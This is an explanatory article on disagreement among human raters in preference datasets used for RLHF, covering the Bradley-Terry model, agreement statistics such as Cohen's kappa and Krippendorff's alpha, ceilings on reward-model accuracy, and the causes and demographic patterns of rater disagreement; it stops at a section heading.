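# Disagreement among raters in human preference data, and how their judgments are combined

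## Preference datasets and the evaluator they stand for

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about which of two or more answers to the same request is better. Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use this data to train their models to give answers people favour. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helps most where no program can check an answer, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear or which of two poems is better. Raters, the people who supply the judgments (much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers), often disagree. The developer then has to turn conflicting judgments of the same answers into something a model can learn from, and the best way to do that depends on whose judgment the model should follow.

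### From a choice to a training signal

Each preference pair in a dataset consists of one prompt and two candidate answers. A rater reads all three and says which answer is better, often also rating how much better it is. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows two scales for this. One has five points with a tie in the middle, while the other, from early work on Claude, has eight points and no midpoint, so raters must favor one answer.

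Raters can also score each answer by itself. For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, three to five raters gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) inferred preferences from the differences between those scores, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps the ratings as supplementary information.

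The next steps have changed little in outline since *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single score. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model stands in for the raters during this stage, so whatever it learned from their choices affects how the language model turns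 out.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) notes that when several people have judged the same pair, someone combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule, before the reward model is trained. For InstructGPT, a single contractor labelled most comparisons because of cost, so there was usually nothing to combine. MultiPref, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, has 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. The official label for each pair is the majority vote.

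### A formula for one noisy judge

To fit scores to choices, developers need a rule that links the two. Most use the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1.1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 1 / 1.33, or about 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

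Training runs the formula backwards. For every recorded choice the reward model incurs a loss equal to −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), and the training algorithm shifts the scores to make the total loss small. Suppose four people judge one pair, three choose A, and each vote enters the data as its own example. The loss on those four examples is smallest when the formula gives A a 75% chance, which is to say when A scores about 1.1 more than B. (With 1-to-5 ratings the usual alternative is to predict each answer's rating directly and minimise the squared error, which pulls the score toward the raters' average.)

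The formula is much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and its independent rediscovery by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. They also give a simple derivation from the assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C equally often, the odds of A beating C are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or a 90% chance.

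The assumption is reasonable for one judge who has a fixed sense of quality and applies it inconsistently, but it can fail badly for a group. If three quarters of raters always rank A over B over C and the other quarter always rank them in reverse, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The formula then requires A to beat C 90% of the time, but A does so only 75% of the time. The formula accounts for the quality of the answers and for chance, but not for differences between raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the model's assumptions and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

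Bradley and Terry knew that pooling judgments can hide disagreement between judges. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) retells an example from their 1952 paper in which two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, with five tastings of each pair. The first taster chose the roast from diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. The pooled data put diet 1 last, although it was the second taster's favourite. Bradley and Terry therefore also fitted scores for each taster separately and tested whether the two agreed. Disagreement between the tasters accounted for all but 1.07 of the total chi-square statistic of 9.58 for differences between the diets. In their approach, each fitted set of scores describes either one judge or several whom a test has shown to be alike.

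Reward modelling has kept the formula and usually goes without the test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls Bradley-Terry the basis of the most common training objective, while *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the data that go into it as noisy, mixed in origin and often labelled by AI judges. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that developers combine the ratings anonymously. Who gave a rating affects it, yet the reward model never receives that information, which makes the rater's identity a case of what they call hidden context. (They also prove that the pooled scores then rank answers by a voting rule, the Borda count.)

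### The reference evaluator

Developers usually collect a contractor's judgments as a stand-in for those of a reference evaluator. The reference evaluator is the person, group or idealised judge whose judgments define a good answer.

Food scientists faced the same question before they could hire a panel. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) distinguishes panels by two purposes, and a panel that is excellent for one is useless for the other. To find out whether a new package changes the flavour of a product, a laboratory needs three to ten trained judges. The judges can have different tastes, but each must be able to repeat a judgment. To find out what will sell, the laboratory needs a large, untrained panel that represents the market.

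RLHF work often leaves the choice of evaluator unstated. Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank that their model follows the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room; and, less directly, the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right one to follow.

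Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have. A rater may extend the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, and the designers can then overrule the rater whenever they disagree. A rater may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or raters may hold authority, like a small legislature drawn from the public, and their verdict then binds the designers even when the designers think it is mistaken. Each role calls for different people and different instructions. Raters told to rate answers for being "helpful, truthful, and harmless", as in the InstructGPT instructions, have to guess which role applies, and Coyne suspects that this guessing explains some of the low agreement among raters reported in the literature.

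### One pair, four targets

MultiPref includes a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate disagreement over length. Suppose three of four raters prefer the long answer and one prefers the short one. The meaning of the lone vote depends on the target, which consists of the reference evaluator and what the developer wants to know about that evaluator's judgments.

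If each comparison has one correct answer, raters disagree because some of them make errors. The correct answer may be a matter of fact, or it may be the one the designers would have picked. When three raters choose one answer and a fourth chooses the other, the chance that the majority is correct depends on how accurate each rater is. If both answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote, and each rater is independently right 75% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 that the majority is correct. But if the fourth rater is an expert who is right 95% of the time and the other three are each right 60% of the time, the odds favour the expert by more than five to one.

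There is evidence that voting removes error in this sense. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used the researchers' own judgment as the standard for a good summary. A single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters matched them 77% of the time. Three raters with 72% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 81%. The gain was smaller at least partly because the researchers were an inconsistent standard, agreeing with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. The raters may also have made some of the same mistakes.

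Some datasets build this target into their cleaning rules. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). It kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. Had the four raters of the necklace pair answered −2, −2, −1 and +2, the rule would have discarded the +2 and recorded −2, so the final label would not show that anyone had preferred the short answer.

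**The majority of a population.** Here the developer wants to give the answer that most people, or most users, would choose. The fourth rater reported a preference accurately and was outvoted. The label is the same as before, but improving it now takes a larger and more representative group of raters. More expert raters would not help, and might make the label worse, because experts are a skewed sample of the public. Four raters are very few for this purpose, since an evenly divided population will produce a 3-to-1 split, in one direction or the other, half the time. As for why a majority should prevail, Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way to settle disputes, and that it gives the losers more reason to accept the result when there are many votes and they can expect to win some of them.

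**The whole spread of a population.** A developer may instead want to know how opinion divides. The correct label for the pair is then the share of people who prefer the long answer, and the best estimate from four raters is 75%. The one vote for the short answer is data, and removing it would raise the estimate to 100%, which is wrong as a description of the group. A majority label has the same defect, since it records a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split identically. Even with all four votes counted, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

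The evaluator may be **the particular user** who typed the question about the necklace and wants either a quick reply or a thorough one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user intended, but acknowledged that the contractors were not the users and might infer wrongly. If this user resembles the fourth rater, that rater's lone vote is the most informative of the four and the other three are misleading. The lone vote is again useful data, but only if the dataset gives some clue to who cast it. Without rater identities, a developer can still estimate the spread of opinion but gets very little help in serving one person.

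### Three explanations of a dissenting vote

The targets define what a vote would be worth if it expressed a considered preference, but it may not express one. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) separates annotation error from legitimate variation. An error has an invalid cause, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a fault in the interface. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce these errors. Legitimate variation comes from ambiguity in the task and from differences between people, and no amount of training should remove it.

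That leaves out a third case, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take from sixty years of survey research. When asked, people often give an opinion they don't have, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such a reply is called a non-attitude. Preferences that people put together on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind, fall between a non-attitude and a firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to choose a voting rule for combining preferences until one knows that the responses are preferences.

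The fourth rater may have made a mistake, may like short answers, or may have no settled opinion about how long advice on necklaces should be. A rater who made a mistake would probably change the vote if it were pointed out. One who likes short answers would vote the same way next week, and one with no settled opinion might vote either way. Only the vote of the rater who likes short answers belongs in an estimate of how opinion divides. The other two kinds of vote distort an estimate, whatever it is meant to measure.

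The same suspicion applies to the three who agreed. Four raters who choose at random will split 3 to 1 half the time, and so will four raters with firm opinions drawn from an evenly divided population. A developer therefore cannot tell from the votes on a single pair which kind of group cast them.

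## Measuring how far raters agree

With thousands of pairs instead of one, a developer can measure how much raters disagree and work out the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on the same data.

### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters per item, it is usually calculated as the share of all rater pairs that agree. If four raters split 3 to 1 on an item, three of the six pairs agree, so raw agreement on that item is 50%.

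Raters who pay no attention also agree some of the time. Two people tossing coins will pick the same answer half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

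Suppose two raters agree on 63% of preference pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26. Their agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

Now suppose two raters label answers as safe or unsafe. They agree 84% of the time, and each says "safe" 90% of the time. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. Raw agreement is 21 points higher than in the first case, yet kappa is less than half as large. Out of 100 answers, both raters call 82 safe and 2 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 16. Kappa is low because each rater calls ten answers unsafe, but they agree on only two of them.

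Low kappas of this kind are common when one label is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that question was 0.411, while another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.846. Both correspond to raw agreement of about 88%, but they estimate chance agreement differently. AC1 uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the frequency of one of the two labels. In the safety example, this gives 0.18, compared with 0.82 for kappa, and AC1 is 0.80. Both statistics are correct, because the raters agree that most answers are safe but hardly agree on which ones are unsafe. The low kappa is a concern for a developer training a filter to catch unsafe answers.

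*PairPref* (2026) reports a quality check in which one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was exactly 0, because a rater who always gives the same label agrees with anyone only as often as chance predicts.

### Rating scales, large crowds and missing ratings

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same failure as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight equal to the square of its distance on the scale:

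weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. This weighting suits ratings of single answers better than ratings that record which of two answers is preferred and how strongly. Suppose the scale runs from −2 (the first answer is much better) to +2 (the second is much better). Two raters who choose −1 and +1 prefer opposite answers, but their disagreement counts the same as one between 0, a tie, and +2, a strong preference. If the main interest is which answer won, it helps to also compute kappa on the winner alone.

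Krippendorff's alpha handles larger and messier groups of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. The developer chooses how to measure disagreement, for example 0 or 1 for a choice between two answers and squared distance for a rating. The formula does not depend on who gave each rating, and items can have different numbers of ratings. (Items with only one rating drop out.)

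When the same two raters judge the items, Cohen's kappa is suitable for pairwise choices and its weighted form for ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is better for a crowd where each person sees only some of the items. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, used alpha for this reason. Fleiss' kappa, another statistic for larger panels, needs the same number of ratings for every item. According to the study, alpha can be sensitive to imbalanced data and is harder to interpret.

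In practice, researchers choose agreement statistics more loosely. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used weighted Cohen's kappa because its roughly 1,000 raters seldom judged the same sets of items. That is arguably a reason to use Krippendorff's alpha instead, since Cohen's kappa assumes the same two raters throughout, each with their own labelling habits.

### The ceiling on reward model accuracy

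Disagreement limits how often a reward model can match its raters. Take one preference pair and let p be the vote share, here the fraction of a large population of raters who prefer answer A. Two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so it always favours the same answer in a pair. If a proportion p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the model matches a random rater with probability p when it favours A and 1 − p when it favours B. It cannot do better than the larger of the two. For p = 0.75, two random raters agree 62.5% of the time, while the best possible model matches a rater 75% of the time, regardless of its size or how much data it is trained on.

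A model that always predicts the majority choice can match raters more often than they match one another. This happened with HH, Anthropic's early dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the largest reward model, which had learned from crowdworkers' choices, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

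For a whole dataset, raw agreement gives a range for the ceiling. If raters agree at a rate R, the ceiling is at least R and at most

(1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is lowest, equal to the agreement rate R, when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on all the others. It is highest when the majority is the same size on every pair, and solving the agreement formula for p gives its value in that case. If raters agree 63% of the time, the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%.

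*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. The models may have been almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it. Raw agreement alone is not enough to tell which, because the same rate can occur whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or confined to some of them.

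The ceiling also depends on whether the model has to predict one rater's choice or the majority choice of a panel. If 75% of raters prefer A, the majority of three random raters favours A 84% of the time, and the majority of five 90% of the time, so a model that always picks A scores higher against panels than against individuals. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge labelled 168 images. The average weighted kappa between two people was 0.531. The model's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 with each person and 0.729 with the majority of all four, which was higher than the kappa between any two people. Much of the increase to 0.729 is probably because the majority label is easier to predict.

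In small panels, the average share of raters on the larger side of the vote overstates the ceiling. If raters chose by coin toss, the true ceiling would be 50%, but this share would average 75% in panels of two or three and 69% in panels of four or five. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated designs. They used the average share of designers in the majority, 74.1%, as the ceiling for a model imitating one designer. Five designers choosing at random would average 68.75% on this measure (the paper gives 62.5%). The reported vote splits imply raw agreement of 57.6%, so by the formula above, the ceiling for predicting one more designer's choice is no more than 69.5%. However, their models had to predict the panel's majority choice, for which the ceiling could be above 74.1%.

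One remedy is to split each item's raters into two groups, estimate the ceiling from one group and score the model against the other group's labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses this method. It treats a score above the ceiling as a sign of leaked test labels, a badly estimated ceiling or mismatched procedures, and never as evidence of superhuman performance.

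Disagreement among raters puts a ceiling on accuracy, which may also explain some of the low scores on benchmarks built from real human choices. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier reward model that scored 94.3% on RewardBench, which has curated correct answers, but only 63.6% on PPE Preference, which uses real human preferences. One of their newer models scored 93.7% and 70.6%, so the earlier model was well below the ceiling on PPE Preference. Without repeated votes on the same pairs, it is unclear how much of the remaining 29 points comes from disagreement among people.

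### Published agreement figures

In many datasets, no two raters judge the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one rater per prompt for both HH and PRISM, although PRISM has 1,500 raters in total. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts.

When several people judge each item, agreement is often modest. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Agreement about toxicity was limited even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2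 answers, with six levels of preference and no option for a tie.

| Dataset | Rating format | Raters per item | Reported agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Usually 1 | 72.6% raw; 77.3% among contractors who supplied no training data | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| HH (2022) | Pairwise choice with strength | 1, plus researchers on about 320 test pairs | About 63% raw, researchers against crowdworkers | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
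| MultiPref | Pairwise choice with strength, ties allowed | 4 | Weighted κ 0.268; 39% of pairs diverging | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, all ratings | Score of 1 to 5 for each answer | 3 to 5 | Weighted κ 0.389; 24% of pairs diverging | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Pairwise choice with strength, no ties | 3 to 5 | Weighted κ 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after | Wang and colleagues |
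| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Pairwise choice with strength, no ties | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Weighted κ 0.890 after filtering | Wang and colleagues |
| US-German ratings (2025) | Score of 1 to 5 for each quality | 3.1 on average | α 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity within groups; some variation on 85.3% of items across all qualities | Ali and colleagues |
| TASTE (2026) | Ranking of 4 designs | 5 | α about 0.19 for overall preference | Zhu and colleagues |
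| Rubric-Calibrated Preferences (2026) | Pairwise choice, and grades of 0 to 4 | About 3 | Choices: 72.1% raw, Fleiss' κ 0.421; grades: α 0.571 | *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* |

The table can't be used to rank these datasets by quality, partly because the meaning of a percentage depends on the number of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 63% for HH. But they were choosing among four answers, where random guessing gives 25% agreement. If all four positions were equally popular, their kappa would be 0.47. The equivalent for HH is 0.26.

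Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

### An experiment with two rating formats

Developers often prefer comparisons to individual scores because they think people make comparisons more reliably. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for COMEDI 2025, a workshop on disagreement in annotation. They took 720 items from HH, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Two of these people judged each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked the better answer,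 or neither, and said how much better it was. The instructions deliberately did not define "quality".

Comparisons were no more reliable than individual scores. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for comparisons that included strength of preference. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences and looked only at which answer won, kappa was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for comparisons.

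The raters tended to disagree about different items in each format. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev also marked an item as ambiguous if its two ratings were three or more points apart, and the sets of ambiguous items from the two formats had an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the difficulty of judging an item depends more on the format than on the item.

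The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. With two raters per item, a single changed vote can turn agreement into disagreement. Raters expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, and some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Testing that would have required raters to repeat the task in the same format. The evidence that overall agreement was similar is stronger because it comes from all 720 items together.

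### Where agreement figures mislead

How ties are counted can greatly change the measured rate of agreement. In the COMEDI experiment, preferences derived from individual scores matched 54% of the time if a tie counted as a separate answer, and 86% if it counted as agreement with either side. For direct comparisons, the figures were 59% and 81%.

Many datasets deal with ties before anyone computes agreement. HH left out ties and choices of the weakest available strength, which removes the pairs most likely to split raters. HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option because its designers wanted raters to look harder for small differences. Scoring answers individually also creates ties. Wang and colleagues found that when both answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, direct comparisons still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. HelpSteer2's preferences in the table come from differences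 between scores, which may partly explain why it has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref.

The highest kappas in the table come from data from which contested items had already been removed. For HelpSteer2, kappa on helpfulness started at 0.465 and rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings of each answer, removed raters who often disagreed with others and reviewed the work. It reached 0.791 when they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining ratings were more than two points apart. In total, the team removed about half of all the ratings. Because the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement, Zhang and colleagues needed the unreleased ratings to study it.

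Selecting the ratings that agree raises kappa even if the judgments are poor, whereas clearer guidelines can improve the judgments themselves. Suppose five people toss coins on every preference pair and the developer keeps the three votes that are most alike. At least three of five votes always match, so the kept votes are unanimous on every pair and kappa is 1. On a six-level scale, selection still raises kappa, but by less. In HelpSteer2-Preference, keeping the three closest ratings and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. A buyer of preference data should ask for the unfiltered kappa and the share of ratings removed. Discussion between raters similarly raises agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons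 and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

Two or three raters per item are enough to estimate average agreement across a large dataset, but not to identify which items are contested. If 75% of people prefer one answer, three raters will be unanimous 44% of the time, making the pair look uncontested, while ten will be unanimous only 6% of the time. The share of items with any disagreement therefore rises with the number of raters. It also rises with the number of points on the scale. Three people picking at random on a five-point scale would disagree at least slightly on 96% of items, which makes the 85.3% in the US-German ratings less striking. That figure is also not comparable with the 39% for MultiPref, which counts only votes for opposite answers where at least one preference was more than slight.

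Researchers often read kappa and alpha against fixed thresholds. Wang and colleagues, for instance, treat values above 0.8 as strong reliability in HelpSteer3-Preference. The same ratings can pass one threshold and fail another. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the alpha of 0.571 for a single grade falls below Krippendorff's threshold for reliability, while the panel's average grade has a reliability of 0.802, which is labelled "good". One would expect this difference when averaging three raters' grades, because their errors partly cancel (3 × 0.571 / (1 + 2 × 0.571) ≈ 0.80).

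High agreement does not guarantee good judgment. Dsouza and Kovatchev had small language models label the same 720 items as their human raters. Pairs of models agreed with each other at kappas of 0.75 or more, but they agreed with the human labels less than the human raters agreed with one another.

Accurate ratings can produce low agreement. If the public splits 75 to 25 on every preference pair, everyone reports a firm opinion, and the majority prefers the first answer in half of the pairs, kappa is 0.25. A developer who wants to know how opinion divides would lose good data by discarding these ratings because kappa fell below a threshold.

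## Finding out why raters disagree

Agreement statistics measure how much raters disagree but not why. To find out why, researchers have to read the pairs that raters disagreed on, compare the judgments of different groups of people, or ask the raters.

### Ten causes in contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs drawn at random from MultiPref and another 100 from HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real users. They identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes.

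| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one answer describes the server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
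| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Listing acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, or rejecting the idea | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum, or calling it impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |
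| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Helping to design a video game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Faults in the answers | A method for finding prime numbers, offered in reply to a different problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The PostgreSQL request is ambiguous, since the user may want the model to describe the database program in character or to simulate its command line. Each answer suits one reading, so raters who interpret the request differently will choose different answers. Raters disagree more often over style than over what the user meant, and most often over length. Earlier research found that raters as a group prefer longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ over how much detail they want.

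A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so the percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset, and adding up the shares within a class counts some pairs more than once. In MultiPref, style played a part in at least 38% and at most 82% of diverging pairs, and refusals in at least 20% and at most 45%. In HelpSteer2, refusals played a part in at most 8%, presumably because its prompts gave models less reason to refuse.

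All these figures come from small hand-coded samples. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, so the gap between 38% and 44% for length means very little. To check the categories, three of the researchers coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. They counted as agreeing only if they named exactly the same set of causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is respectable for such a strict test, but the coders still disagreed quite often about the causes.

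A more serious limitation is that the coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the pairs, without interviewing the raters. A coder can easily see that two answers differ in length, but the rater who chose the shorter one may have had another reason or clicked the wrong button.

The taxonomy also has no category for mistakes by raters. Its "errors" class covers faults in the answers. A rater may miss such a fault, which is a mistake, or may notice it and mind it less than others do, which is a judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the taxonomy as evidence that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error, but the "errors" class does not measure annotation error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preference rather than rater error. This is plausible, but their evidence shows only that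 most contested pairs contain something careful raters could disagree about.

Many of the disagreements were strong. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters thought one answer was significantly better, and others thought the same of the other answer.

### Differences between social groups

Some of the disagreement between raters is related to their social backgrounds. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited a deliberately wide range of raters for DICES (2023), a dataset of safety judgments about conversations with AI. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that demographic traits systematically predicted the disagreement among these raters.

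A systematic difference can still be small, as the US-German study by Ali and colleagues illustrates. Each participant rated five answers on all five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes instructed to reply as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. They excluded about a quarter of recruited participants for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings.

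The researchers reduced the five-point scale to "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", then analysed the ratings with a cumulative link mixed model, a form of regression for ordered categories. The model estimates the effect of one trait while holding the others constant, and accounts for some participants generally giving higher ratings than others. The results are odds ratios, so the paper's statement that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's. The last column below converts each odds ratio into the share of a group that would agree that an answer has the quality if half of the comparison group agreed.

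| Quality | Groups | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men compared with women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men compared with women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives compared with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black compared with White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives compared with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
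| Emotional awareness | Black compared with White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 compared with 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

The analysis estimated 70 effects, 14 for each quality, and three or four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Seven passed, all with p-values of 0.01 or less, so most of them are probably real. The age effect is odd, because people in their forties and people over 60 rated helpfulness much as the youngest group did. Whether participants lived in Germany or the United States made no detectable difference to any of the five ratings.

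These differences are small next to the variation within each group, so a rater's gender or politics is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular answer. If a random woman and a random man rate the same answer, the estimated gender effect implies that the woman will lean toward the harsher view of its toxicity about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. The age effect, the largest in the table, implies about 59% for the same kind of comparison. Alpha for toxicity within groups was at most 0.44, whereas members of the same group would largely agree if group membership explained most of the disagreement.

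Small group differences still affect averages, because a tendency shared by a group doesn't cancel out as a panel grows, the way random differences between individuals do. A panel of men would on average rate these answers as slightly less toxic than a panel of women, and hiring more men would not change that. The size of the effect may well differ on other topics, since every prompt in this study concerned gender.

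The ratings also point to a source of disagreement that has little to do with groups. Participants rated 20.8% of the answers they considered emotionally aware as toxic, and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Two people can agree that an answer is both warm and sexist and still disagree about whether it is better than a cold, unbiased one. A dataset that records only their overall preferences would not show that they agreed about the answer's qualities.

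### Whether expertise removes disagreement

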